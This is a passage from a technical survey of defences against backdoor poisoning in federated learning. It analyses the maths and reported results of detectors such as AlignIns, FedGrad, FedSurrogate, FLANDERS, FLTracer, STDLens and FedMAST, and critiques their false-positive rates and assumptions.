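$$p=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i)\Big).$$

It then measures how often an update agrees with the majority on its own $k$ largest entries:

$$\rho_i = 1-\frac{\big\lVert(\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_i)-p)\odot \operatorname{Top}_k(\Delta_i)\big\rVert_0}{k}.$$

$\operatorname{Top}_k(\Delta_i)$ has a 1 for each of the $k$ entries of $\Delta_i$ with the largest absolute values and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries, which here are the disagreements. By default, $k$ is 30% of the number of parameters.

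For example, the update (0.9, −0.8, 0.7, 0.1, −0.1, 0.05) disagrees with the majority signs (+, +, +, +, −, +) only on the second entry, −0.8. The agreement is 5/6 over all six entries but 2/3 over the three largest in magnitude. An update from a real network has many small entries, often with nearly random signs, so leaving them out makes a disagreement on the large entries easier to see.

The server converts both scores into distances from the round's median. For a set of scores $X$ with standard deviation $\sigma$,

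$$\lambda_i=\frac{x_i-\operatorname{med}(X)}{\sigma}.$$

AlignIns keeps an update only if $|\lambda_i|$ is at most 1 for both scores, so it rejects updates that agree too little with the majority and updates that agree too much. When Xu and colleagues had attackers copy the majority signs, the attackers' agreement was exactly 1, which the filter flagged, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1.8%. A second attack, which copied the signs of individual honest updates, reached 2.3%.

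A cutoff of one standard deviation is strict. If honest scores followed a bell curve and the two scores were independent, the filter would reject about 53% of honest updates. Attackers with extreme scores would increase $\sigma$, so the filter would accept more honest updates, along with the less extreme malicious ones.

Finally, the server sets a bound $c$ at the median length of the updates it has kept, shortens any that exceed it, and averages them:

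$$\tilde\Delta=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{i\in S'}\Delta_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right),$$

where $S'$ is the set of updates that passed. Clipping first would not change the two scores, since neither depends on length. Clipping last means that honest clients are more likely to determine the bound.

### What the first tests found

The main experiments had 20 clients, all taking part in every round. Four were malicious and poisoned up to half their data. On evenly split CIFAR-10, AlignIns reduced the average ASR over three attacks to 2.21%, compared with 61.68% for FedAvg. An ideal filter that removed exactly the malicious updates would still have had an ASR of 2.06%, because even a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake. With no attack, main-task accuracy was 88.6%, less than a point below FedAvg. Discarding many honest updates evidently lowers accuracy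 only slightly when the remaining clients have similar data. On unevenly split CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, it lowered accuracy by about four points.

Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table gives the ASR under BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 for the uneven split.

| Parts in use | Even split | Uneven split |
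|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement only | 2.88% | 94.07% |
| Cosine only | 3.82% | 77.58% |
| Both | 2.04% | 47.04% |
| Both, then clipping | 2.44% | 1.70% |

On evenly split data, either score is nearly enough. On uneven data, sign agreement alone did worse than FedAvg with no defence, which had an ASR of 86.33% in the same setting. With both scores together, enough malicious updates still passed for the backdoor to work almost half the time. The full method's success therefore depends on clipping, which acts on an update's size rather than its direction. Xu and colleagues say that clipping improves the detection of malicious updates, but it happens after filtering, so it can't change which updates pass in the same round. It can help in later rounds by leaving a cleaner shared model. They did not test clipping alone in this comparison, so it is unclear how much the directional scores contribute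 to the final ASR of 1.70%.

The ASR also depends on the settings. Without clipping, the ASR on uneven data was 47% when using the largest 30% of entries, 78% with 50%, and 62% with 70%. With the full method, doubling both cutoffs to two standard deviations raised it from 1.7% to 57%. Halving only the cosine cutoff, which makes the filter stricter, raised the ASR from 2.3% to 63.6% against an attack that keeps the malicious model close to the shared one.

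### What the robustness bound assumes

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared distance between AlignIns's output and the honest average $\bar\Delta$. With $m$ malicious clients among $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\tilde\Delta-\bar\Delta\rVert^2\le\Big(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\Big)\Big[\Big(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+1\Big)(2\bar\nu+\bar\zeta)+8c^2\Big].$$

Here $\bar\nu$ bounds the variance in honest clients' gradients from sampling small batches, and $\bar\zeta$ bounds how far their true gradients are from the average of those gradients. The proof assumes that both bounds are finite and that the stochastic gradients are unbiased. It also requires $m<n/(3+\varepsilon)$ for some positive $\varepsilon$, so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious. The local learning rate must be at most $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the number of local steps.

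Another condition is that the filter keeps at least $n-2m$ updates, which is 12 of 20 in the main experiments. The default cutoffs may well violate this condition, because they would keep about nine under the bell-curve assumption.

Even where the conditions hold, the bound gives little assurance about the filter. Clipping alone keeps the norm of the output at or below $c$. If the honest average also has norm at most $c$, which is likely when honest updates point in different directions, the squared distance between the output and that average is at most $4c^2$ whatever the filter lets through. The stated bound is never below $8c^2$. An intermediate line of the proof is tighter. For four attackers among 20 clients, it has about $2.7c^2$ in place of the $8c^2$ term, but it also has another term that grows as honest clients diverge. Like the Multi-Krum bound, the result limits only distance,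 not the ASR.

### Later tests by other teams

Other researchers have since used AlignIns as a baseline, with very uneven results. In the Fashion-MNIST comparison where RLR did badly, AlignIns kept the ASR of BadNets attacks between 2.7% and 8.4%.

AlignIns was less dependable in Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, which introduces a rival detector called SURA. They also used 20 clients with four attackers, but with CIFAR-100 and a far more skewed data split (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). AlignIns held the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% for four of six attacks. Under BadNets, the simplest of the six, the mean ASR was 33.68% with a standard deviation of 46.83 points, and an attack that enlarged its updates gave almost the same figures. Three runs would produce these numbers if the backdoor failed in two and worked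 almost perfectly in the third, and Kim and colleagues confirm that the defence collapses on some runs. The mean is therefore misleading for a server that trains its model once, because the likely outcomes are near-complete protection or almost none.

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, found that AlignIns failed much more consistently. They trained on CIFAR-10, and their server drew ten of 100 clients in each round. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.9, so unusually skewed data are unlikely to explain the failures. The table shows how AlignIns performed against three attacks. The first aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer, the second (DBA) divides the trigger among several clients, and the third (3DFed) coordinates clients in different roles. The ASR is the average over the last 100 of 200 rounds.

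| Attack | Malicious clients among ten | ASR | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise alignment | 3 | 100% | 53.8% | 65.2% |
| DBA | 4 | 90.2% | 18.9% | 54.0% |
| 3DFed | 3 | 99.0% | 28.1% | 51.8% |

The false positive rates are close to or above the 53% that the bell-curve calculation predicts. Against layer-wise alignment, AlignIns did worse than chance. It rejected 65% of honest updates but only 46% of malicious ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were correct in rounds where 30% of the clients were malicious. In the DBA test, it caught 81% of the malicious updates, but the 19% it missed were enough to sustain the backdoor. That test had four attackers among ten clients, which is more than the robustness bound allows, but the other two tests were within the bound.

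Subramanian and colleagues also built an adaptive attack to test their own detector, FedMAST. The attack reduces the visible traces in an update's size, direction and distribution across layers. Although it was not designed against AlignIns, its attack success rate (ASR) with AlignIns was 99.53% over the full run, almost the same as the 100% with plain averaging. With FLAME, the older defence that filters by direction and then clips, the ASR was 32.84%.

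Both papers promote a competing detector, and their experiments differ from the original in the model and the data split. Subramanian and colleagues also used a larger share of attackers in the three tests in the table. Neither paper establishes which difference caused the failures. The original adaptive tests covered only attackers that copied signs, and the good results against them did not extend to attacks that disguised several properties of an update at once.

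## Which layers and classes carry the trace

Most of the measures so far reduce an entire update to one or two numbers and treat all the parameters alike, but a backdoor may depend on very few of them. *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* tests an image classifier with 537,610 parameters, of which only ten are output biases, one per class. Suppose an honest update changes every parameter by about one unit, and a backdoor changes only the output biases, by ten more units each. The whole update becomes 0.09% longer and turns by about 2.5 degrees. But if the server measures only the ten biases, the malicious update is ten times as long as an honest one. *FedSurrogate* also criticizes detectors that treat all layers uniformly, because they dilute the signal across millions of clean parameters.

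Researchers focused on the last layer because each of its outputs corresponds to one class. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by training on mislabeled examples, and this layer's gradients depend directly on the labels.

### The gradient of an output bias

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $c$ a score

$$q_c=\sum_l W_{c,l}\,z_l+b_c,$$

where the $z_l$ are the outputs of the previous layer, $W$ holds the weights and $b_c$ is the bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c=e^{q_c}/\sum_k e^{q_k}$. For an example with label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

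$$L=-\ln p_y=-q_y+\ln\sum_k e^{q_k}.$$

Raising $b_c$ raises $q_c$ by the same amount, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c}=p_c-\mathbf 1[y=c],$$

where the last term is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a client's examples, the gradient is

$$g_c=\bar p_c-s_c,$$

the mean predicted probability of the class minus the share of examples labelled with it. These gradients always add up to zero across the classes.

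Suppose a client has 100 examples, ten from each of ten classes, and an untrained model that gives every class a probability of 0.1. All ten bias gradients are zero. An attacker then relabels 20 examples, two from each class, as the target class. Two of these already belonged to the target class, so it now has 28 examples and every other class has eight. The target's gradient changes from 0 to 0.10 − 0.28 = −0.18, and each of the others changes to 0.10 − 0.08 = +0.02. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the client's update raises the target's bias and slightly lowers the rest.

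An honest client would send the same bias gradients, −0.18 for one class and +0.02 for each of the others, if 28% of its examples really belonged to the first class and 8% to each of the rest. The formula contains only predictions and label counts, so it can't be used to distinguish false labels from unusual data.

The two clients become easier to tell apart once the shared model has learned the main task. Suppose it classifies ordinary images correctly and with confidence. The honest client's mean prediction for its common class is then 0.28, which matches its labels, so the gradient for that class is zero. If the trigger does not affect the model's predictions, the model assigns the attacker's relabelled images to their true classes, and the gradient for the target class is still −0.18. This difference disappears once the model has learned the backdoor, and it can fade sooner, as it did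 for Bilgin's lone attacker.

Chen and Vikalo (2023), in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, put the same relationship to a different use, which is to find honest clients with balanced data and select them more often. They derive the expected change in a client's bias after $R$ passes over its data with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\mathbb E[\Delta b_i]=\eta R\Big(D_i\sum_c \mathcal E_c-\mathcal E_i\Big).$$

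Here $D_i$ is the share of the client's examples with label $i$, and $\mathcal E_i$ is the average probability the model wrongly gives to class $i$ on examples of other classes. In an untrained model every $\mathcal E_i$ is 0.1, which reproduces the example above. The $\mathcal E_i$ shrink as the model improves, and so does the trace left by an honest client's label imbalance. The server knows neither $D_i$ nor $\mathcal E_i$, so it can't simply solve for the label shares, but it can rank clients by how balanced their data look.

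*Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) derives a similar formula for inferring which labels a client holds. This weakens Wilkerson and colleagues' argument that last-layer inspection reduces the risk to privacy because the server examines only a small part of each update. That part is unusually informative about a client's data.

### Bias changes as a detector

Bilgin's case for the output biases uses a slightly different derivation, for squared error and a single sigmoid output. The gradient of a last-layer weight contains the prediction error multiplied by the previous layer's output, whereas the bias gradient lacks this second factor. Bilgin concludes that mislabelled data should produce especially large bias gradients. However, the previous layer's output can be greater than one, so the bias gradient reflects the error more directly but need not be larger.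 The experiments give stronger support, because with one attacker among ten clients, only the output biases changed abnormally.

The learning rate strongly affected how long the abnormality lasted. At 0.01, it faded within a few rounds. At 0.1, the attacker's biases jumped up and down in most rounds as the attacker competed with the honest clients, and the backdoor eventually worked without harming the main task. At 0.001, the abnormality persisted but was much smaller. The right value for a fixed threshold on bias changes would therefore depend on the clients' training settings.

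Wilkerson and colleagues compare clients within each round instead of using a fixed threshold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, malicious clients added a pattern to half of their dog pictures and relabelled them as horses. In a balanced dataset this leaves 5% dogs and 15% horses, so if the model gives every class equal probability, the bias for dogs falls and the bias for horses rises by the same amount. They therefore check the smallest and largest of each client's ten bias changes, along with the standard deviation and skewness. The server accepts a client only if its smallest change is above one percentile of the round, its largest is below another, and either the standard deviation or the skewness is below a third cutoff.

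The test is very strict as Wilkerson and colleagues describe it. They set the lower limit for the smallest change at the round's 75th percentile, so at most about a quarter of clients can pass. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the server would reject at least six of the nine honest ones. They report no detection rates but acknowledge that the test excludes some honest updates. On evenly split CIFAR-10, the test cut the ASR from 91.0% to 8.3% and main-task accuracy from 79.5% to 73.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier task, the ASR fell from 100% to 0.7% and accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

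Another experiment used the unevenly distributed digits from 3,383 writers, with 33 clients in each round. The bias changes from malicious and honest clients overlapped much more here. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after 200 rounds for the bias test, for RLR (the rule that reverses contested coordinates), and for both applied in sequence.

| Defence | ASR, 10% malicious | ASR, 30% malicious |
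|---|---|---|
| Bias test | 0.84% | 98.7% |
| RLR | 0.16% | 99.89% |
| Bias test, then RLR | 1.6% | 1.5% |

At 30%, each defence failed almost completely on its own, but the combination remained effective. A plausible explanation is that the bias test removes enough attackers for the honest clients to win RLR's vote on signs. The combination also kept main-task accuracy at about 93%, compared with 87% for RLR alone at the lower attack level.

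### The size of the last-layer gradient

*Towards defending adaptive backdoor attacks in Federated Learning* (Yang, Gu and He) presents FLSec, which scores each client by the length of its whole last-layer gradient. The server removes a set share of clients, starting with the highest scores. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the score rose with the share of poisoned examples in a batch, and the gap between malicious and honest clients was clearest in the last layer.

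This score has the same difficulty with unusual honest clients. In the untrained model above, the attacker's bias gradient has length $\sqrt{0.18^2+9\times0.02^2}\approx0.19$. An honest client whose data contain only one class has a bias gradient of −0.9 for that class and +0.1 for each of the others, which gives a length of about 0.95, so FLSec would remove the honest client first. Yang and colleagues turned the detector on only after ten rounds on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-10, by which time ordinary examples should produce much smaller gradients.

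FLSec reduced backdoor accuracy on MNIST from 99.83% to below 0.5% against an attacker that replaced the model in a single round. It also worked on a set of loan records. On CIFAR-10 it stopped single attackers but only weakened attacks that split the trigger among several clients. The false positive rate is hard to determine because the paper defines its pruning rate as the share of clients removed and recommends 50%, but reports its main MNIST results at 90%. If 90% is actually the share kept, the server removed one client in ten, which matches the number of attackers in the single-attacker tests.

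### Patterns across classes

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the pattern of gradients across classes as well as their size. For each class, the server adds up the gradients of all the weights leading to that output and records the bias gradient separately, so a ten-class model gives 20 numbers per client. Attackers with the same target and similar poisoned data should have similar patterns, while honest clients with non-IID data should differ from one another. So the detector, like FoolsGold, treats close resemblance between clients as suspicious.

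The detector has three parts:

1. A "soft" filter scores each client by the cosine similarity between two quantities: the deviation of its last-layer weights from the round's average, and the average last-layer gradient. It flags clients whose running score is above the median, or above 0.5 if the median is higher.
2. After a number of rounds, a "hard" filter also divides clients into two groups by the similarity of their class patterns. It takes the client closest to its neighbours, measured as in Krum, to be honest, and flags the group that does not contain it.
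3. A trust score then clears flagged clients that the filters have seldom flagged before.

Nguyen and colleagues tested each part on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of the clients malicious. The backdoor used rare images that honest clients were unlikely to hold.

| Parts in use | Recall | False positive rate | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter | 95% | 36% | 48.2% |
| Hard filter | 68% | 35% | 76.0% |
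| Either filter | 100% | 43% | 3.0% |
| Either filter, then trust score | 100% | 30% | 2.5% |

The paper's abstract describes detection of malicious clients as almost 100% correct, which is true of recall. But if a quarter of clients were malicious and the false positive rate were 30%, only about 53% of flagged clients would be malicious. The soft filter inevitably produces many false positives because its cutoff is at or below the median, so it flags at least half the clients. Even with perfect recall, it would flag at least a third of the honest ones. When the soft filter was used alone, it missed 5% of malicious updates, which was enough for the backdoor to work almost half the time.

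*FedSurrogate* later tested FedGrad and found far more false positives. The test split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 20 clients, four of them malicious. When each attacker used the full trigger, FedGrad caught every malicious update but also flagged 71.5% of honest ones. Against Neurotoxin, it caught 1% of malicious updates and flagged 98% of honest ones, and the attack success rate was 99.93%. This suggests that FedGrad separated the two groups almost perfectly but labeled the wrong one malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, it caught every Neurotoxin update but also flagged 48% of honest ones.

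### Fragments of a middle layer

ARIBA, the detector that Mi and colleagues built, breaks up one convolutional layer. Such a layer consists of many kernels, small grids of weights that each respond to a local feature such as an edge. The server subtracts the average update from each client's update and treats the change in each kernel as a separate fragment $M$. It then measures how unusual the fragment is by its Mahalanobis distance,

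$$d=\sqrt{(M-\bar M)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(M-\bar M)},$$

where $\bar M$ is the average fragment and $\Sigma$ is the fragments' covariance. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which fragments normally vary little. If each client has $m$ fragments and the server assumes $\tilde k$ attackers, it marks the $\tilde k m$ most distant fragments as outliers and removes the $\tilde k$ clients with the most outliers. A client with one strange kernel is safe, while a client with many moderately strange ones is not.

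Mi and colleagues tested ARIBA on 50 clients, five of them malicious, and set the server's estimate of malicious clients to ten. ARIBA caught all five attackers for each of three backdoors: one that targeted particular images, one triggered by an added pattern, and one triggered by a feature already in the scene. Because the server always removed ten clients, it also removed five of the 45 honest ones, a false positive rate of 11%, but this did not reduce main-task accuracy.

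The attackers in these tests enlarged their updates tenfold and attacked in a single round near convergence, which made them easier to find. ARIBA missed some attackers when the enlargement was very small. Mi and colleagues argue that these misses hardly matter because the backdoor was then too weak to be a threat, but their single-round test doesn't show whether an attacker could build up a backdoor over many rounds.

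Mi and colleagues found that ARIBA worked with every layer they tried, but the middle layers best separated malicious from benign clients. This conflicts with Bilgin's finding that only the output biases looked abnormal, but the two studies measured different things. Bilgin recorded the largest change in a group of parameters, while Mi and colleagues looked for unusual combinations of changes within a kernel. They also used a different network and enlarged the malicious updates.

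### Singular values

Length and direction do not describe whether a layer's update consists of one dominant pattern or many weaker ones. Singular value decomposition writes the update, arranged as a matrix, as a sum of simple patterns with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, called singular values. Subramanian and colleagues use two summaries of them in FedMAST:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j,\quad p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_k\sigma_k}.$$

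$R$ is the largest singular value of an update divided by the sum of all its singular values, and the spectral entropy $H$ is high when the singular values are nearly equal. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give $R=0.8$ and $H=0.64$, while 4, 3 and 3 give $R=0.4$ and $H=1.09$. Enlarging an update changes neither measure, and two updates at right angles can have the same $R$ and $H$. The two measures can therefore reveal a difference that length and cosine similarity miss.

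It is less clear which values should count as suspicious. In the last layer, the weight gradient from one example is the product of one vector of class errors and one vector of inputs, so it forms a single pattern. Many similar triggered images with the same false label should therefore strengthen one pattern and raise $R$. Subramanian and colleagues instead treat low $R$ as suspicious in the later stages of their network. Their spectral score rises when a client's $R$ is low and its $H$ is high compared with other clients, and they average the score over each client's appearances.

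Against the attack that aligns malicious updates with honest ones layer by layer, FedMAST caught 99.67% of the malicious updates with this score and 29.63% without it, with a false positive rate of 23–25% in both cases. It caught 34.57% when the score measured only how far the spectral values were from normal in each round and ignored the direction. But the spectral score alone flagged none of the malicious updates in 3DFed, the attack with coordinated roles, while FedMAST's other measures caught them all. A low $R$ is evidently a trace of only some backdoor attacks.

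*Defending the Edge* (2025) instead uses the largest singular value of the network's largest layer, and reports that this value stays within tight bounds for honest updates and exceeds them for enlarged ones. The value grows in proportion to the update, so unlike $R$ and $H$ it partly measures size. The paper also reports that malicious clients' five largest eigenvalues were on average 68% lower than honest clients', and attributes this to the backdoor objective restricting what the client learns. If all five fell by the same proportion, their relative shares would not change.

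### Inspecting several layers together

The main objection to examining only the last layer is that a backdoor can be in other layers. If an earlier layer learns to turn the trigger into features that the last layer already associates with the target class, the last layer's weights need to change very little. Some attacks deliberately concentrate their malicious changes in the layers that matter most to the backdoor.

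*FedSurrogate* responds by choosing the layers afresh each round. For every layer $\ell$, the server calculates the average cosine distance between clients' updates to that layer:

$$d_\ell=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\Delta_i^\ell,\Delta_j^\ell)\big).$$

The method selects the five layers with the highest values, groups clients by their updates to those layers, and provisionally trusts the largest group. This approach is based on the idea that attackers' updates point in a different direction from honest clients' updates in the layers where the backdoor is being learned. But honest clients' updates also differ from each other. With 16 honest clients and four attackers, 120 of the 190 pairs consist of two honest clients, and only 64 consist of an attacker and an honest client. A layer can therefore rank highly just because honest clients have different data. A second stage corrects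 some of the resulting mistakes by checking a fixed set of layers and averaging each client's score over time.

Across four image datasets and three attacks, the full method caught 98.8–100% of malicious updates and flagged 1.1–9.1% of honest ones. An attack that poisoned only the most important layers was harder to separate from honest updates on CIFAR-10, where recall fell to 95.5% and the false positive rate rose to 16.4%, although the ASR was only 1.08%. On CIFAR-100, the same attack made little difference. The defence failed as the share of malicious clients neared half. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

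Inspecting more layers also gives an honest client more chances to look unusual. If a server ran ten independent checks, each with a 2% false positive rate, and rejected any client that failed one, it would reject about 18% of honest updates. FedMAST combines 22 structural measures with a spectral score. To reduce false positives, it rejects a client if it fails two of the three main structural and historical tests, but the spectral score alone can also lead to rejection. In the main test against layer-wise alignment, FedMAST still rejected 23.75% of honest updates.

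## A client's updates across rounds

An honest client with unusual data can look suspicious every time the server compares it with other clients. Comparing the client with its own past should avoid this, because its data usually change little from one round to the next. The server predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and measures how wrong the prediction was:

$$s_i^t=d\big(\Delta_i^t,\hat\Delta_i^t\big),\qquad \hat\Delta_i^t=f\big(\Delta_i^{t-1},\Delta_i^{t-2},\dots\big).$$

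Here $f$ is a forecasting rule and $d$ is a distance. A client with an unusually high $s$ has behaved unlike itself.

In the two-weight example, the backdoored update (1, 0.3) blended in with honest updates that varied by up to 30 degrees. If each honest client stays within, say, 5 degrees of its own usual direction, a client that switches from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3) stands out because its direction changes by 16.7 degrees. But a client that sends (1, 0.3) in every round shows no such change. The method therefore depends on how steady honest clients are and on when the attacker starts and stops.

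### Forecasting rules

The simplest forecast is a moving average. Tabassum and Wu (2026), in *STAR-FL*, keep one for each client and compare it with the client's latest update:

$$R_i^t=\beta R_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\Delta_i^t,\qquad \gamma_i^t=\cos(R_i^t,\Delta_i^t).$$

The server groups the clients by $\gamma$ and flags the smaller group. In the printed formula, the "prediction" $R_i^t$ already includes the update it is meant to predict, which makes sudden changes look milder. With $\beta=0.5$, an update at right angles to an equally long past average scores 0.71 instead of 0. A client's first update always scores 1, because $R$ starts at zero.

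STAR-FL combines this test with two others. One clusters the last-layer updates and marks the cluster with the most similar members as suspicious, and the other takes a vote on signs, as in RLR. The experiments used 20 clients, with half taking part in each round, and the attackers added a trigger to their data every third round. With 30% of clients malicious and CIFAR-10 evenly split, STAR-FL had an ASR of 4.1%, compared with 77.5% for FedAvg. Main-task accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.6%.

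The moving average probably contributes little to the defense. With 10% of clients malicious, the ASR was 6.5% with the moving average alone, 4.6% with clustering alone and 4.7% with the sign vote alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the sign vote alone did better than the full method. In another test, the attackers poisoned every round, added noise and used several triggers. The ASR was still only 4.3%, even though these attackers had no honest rounds for their poisoned updates to differ from.

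An honest client's update also changes because the shared model has moved, and a moving average ignores this. FLDetector, from 2022, corrects for it with an estimate of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how a gradient changes as the weights change:

$$\hat g_i^t=g_i^{t-1}+\hat H_t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}).$$

The toy case with two honest clients, whose losses are $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$, shows why this can work on uneven data. If the shared weight moves from 0 to 0.5, one gradient changes from −1 to −0.5 and the other from 1 to 1.5. Both rise by 0.5, so a single Hessian of 1 correctly predicts both, even though one loss is lowest at 1 and the other at −1. If a third honest client had the steeper loss $(w-1)^2$, its gradient would change from −2 to −1, but the same Hessian would predict −1.5. In *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*,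 Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues attribute FLDetector's difficulties with uneven data to this kind of error, since one matrix has to suit every honest client.

Their own detector, FLANDERS, which dates from 2023, forecasts all the clients together. The server puts the clients' models side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$ and predicts

$$\hat\Theta_t=A\,\Theta_{t-1}B,$$

where $A$ relates the weights to each other and $B$ relates the clients to each other. It fits both matrices to the last few rounds by least squares, using 500 randomly chosen weights to keep the calculation manageable. It then discards the clients furthest from their forecasts. In its records, it replaces each discarded model with an earlier one from the same client or with the shared model. Without this step, Gabrielli and colleagues explain, a client's second poisoned model would be close to its first and would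 look normal.

In Gabrielli and colleagues' main tests, all 100 clients took part in every round. With a fifth of the clients malicious, FLANDERS had perfect recall and precision against three of four attacks, but only 13% against the fourth on two of the four datasets. FLDetector scored about 20%, no better than guessing. The attackers were a new random set of clients each round, which put FLDetector at a disadvantage because it averages a client's errors over past rounds. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that this averaging works well when the same clients attack throughout.

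FLANDERS's precision also equals its recall in every test, which happens when the server discards exactly as many clients as there are attackers. A real server would lack this advantage because it wouldn't know the number of attackers. More importantly, all four attacks were untargeted, so the results don't directly measure how well FLANDERS detects backdoors. When an attacker knew which weights the server had sampled, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower with FLANDERS (10%) than with plain averaging (25%).

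### Tracking a change of data

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested *FLTracer* against backdoors. They track a summary of each client instead of its whole update. For every convolutional layer, the server measures how the client's kernels differ from other clients' kernels, then compares the result with the client's average from earlier rounds. They call this comparison the domain distance because it should change when the client's training data change.

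A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, predicts a client's next domain distance from its last one, the shared model and a term for the client's data. The server fits the filter to three rounds from each client and can adjust the data term every round, so that gradual changes do not raise an alarm. A client looks suspicious if its actual distance exceeds the prediction, particularly if the excess grows towards the deeper layers.

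FLTracer uses this history mainly to check the results of a separate test. That test compares clients within the round and picks out suspects, including some honest clients with very unusual data. The Kalman filter then helps to clear the honest clients, because their data have not changed. Across 24 combinations of dataset, model and backdoor attack, the complete detector had an average recall of 99.13% and an average false positive rate of 2.29%, compared with 47.67% and 29.34% for FLAME. Even when each client held only one class, FLTracer caught 94% of malicious updates and flagged 7.67% of honest ones.

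Every backdoor attack began at round 200, after the model had converged and each attacker had built up a long clean record. This schedule should produce a sudden change in the attacker's updates. An attacker that poisoned its data from the first round would have no clean record to compare against, although comparing clients within the same round might still catch it.

Honest clients can change suddenly too, for example when a hospital opens a new department. Zhang and colleagues accept that the server will lose such clients. They also tested a gradual change on driving images. Clients trained on daytime scenes for 200 rounds, then added dusk scenes and later night scenes. The detector blocked a backdoor attack that began just as clients added the dusk scenes.

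### Attackers that repeat themselves

In *STDLens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2023) report the opposite pattern, in which malicious clients were the consistent ones. The attackers tampered with an object detector's training labels so that it would mislabel people, draw their outlines wrongly or miss them. These attacks are targeted, but they have no trigger, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense.

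STDLens reduces each last-layer gradient to two numbers and splits the gradients into two clusters. For each client, it then averages the distance between successive gradients in the same cluster. Malicious clients sent nearly the same gradient each time, while honest clients' gradients varied more. The server therefore treats the cluster with the smaller average distance as malicious. It permanently expels that cluster's members but puts borderline cases on a watchlist.

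With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious and ten taking part in each round, STDLens found every attacker within 20 to 30 rounds and expelled no honest client. Clustering without the history also found them all, but its precision was as low as 53%. By round 20, random sampling would on average have left two or three of the 20 attackers unselected, so the perfect recall presumably covers only those that had taken part. STDLens also caught attackers that sent honest updates 5–15% of the time, because it measures consistency separately within each cluster and keeps the lower value. When the attack started after round 100, STDLens had expelled the last attacker by round 130.

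The disagreement over consistency comes largely from the attack schedules that the researchers chose.

| Detector | Attack schedule in the main tests | Expected trace |
|---|---|---|
| STAR-FL | Poisoning every third round | Repeated switches |
| FLANDERS | A new random set of attackers each round | Repeated switches |
| FLTracer | Poisoning from round 200 onwards | One sudden change |
| STDLens | Poisoning whenever selected | Near-identical updates |

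An attacker with a fixed backdoor objective keeps pushing the model in the same direction, while one that alternates between honest and poisoned training keeps changing direction. The server's operator does not know in advance which kind of attacker is present. Flagging both unusual change and unusual steadiness will also increase the number of honest clients flagged.

How honest clients behave also depends on the experiment. Chow and colleagues divided their images among the clients at random, so no honest client had distinctive data that would push the model the same way each time. When the data is uneven, honest clients' updates can be very similar from round to round. In the toy case, the two clients' updates cancel and the shared weight stays at 0, so each client sends the same update every round. Both would be perfectly consistent by STDLens's measure.

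### FedMAST

FedMAST, the detector by Subramanian and colleagues, combines each client's record with a record of what accepted updates have looked like. It calculates 22 features of every update, in five groups:

- overall size and distance from typical updates
- direction
- the division of the change among layers
- the statistical shape of the change within layers
- agreement with other clients in particular layers

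It then converts each feature $x$ into a distance from the round's median,

$$z=\frac{x-\operatorname{med}(x)}{1.4826\,\operatorname{MAD}(x)},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation.

The round score averages the two largest values of $|z|$ in each group and takes the highest group average. The history score does the same after comparing the $z$ values with those of previously accepted updates from all clients. The pair score is the largest value of $\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$ over four fixed pairs of features. Subramanian and colleagues chose pairs in which hiding one trace should enlarge the other. One pair, for example, consists of an update's distance from the historical norm and the size of its change in the network's last convolutional stage. The formula only combines the sizes of two deviations, so it does not test whether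 the features have stopped moving together. The pair score still improved detection, raising recall against one model-replacement attack from 92% to 99%.

Spectral drift is the only evidence from a client's own record that can get the client rejected. At each appearance, the server adds the client's spectral score $s$, which is high when its singular values are unusually even, to a running average:

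$$D\leftarrow 0.7\,D+0.3\,s.$$

Because $s$ keeps its sign, an honest client's fluctuations partly cancel in the running average. If the client's scores vary independently around zero, the average eventually varies only 42% as much as a single score, while a constant bias keeps its full size. FedMAST looks for a client that always deviates in the same direction, which makes it closer to STDLens than to STAR-FL in this respect.

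The server decides as follows:

1. It sets a threshold for each of the round, pair and history scores at three scaled MADs above the median, and rejects a client that exceeds at least two of them.
2. It also rejects a client on spectral drift alone, once the client has appeared five times, if the drift is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of clients with that much history.
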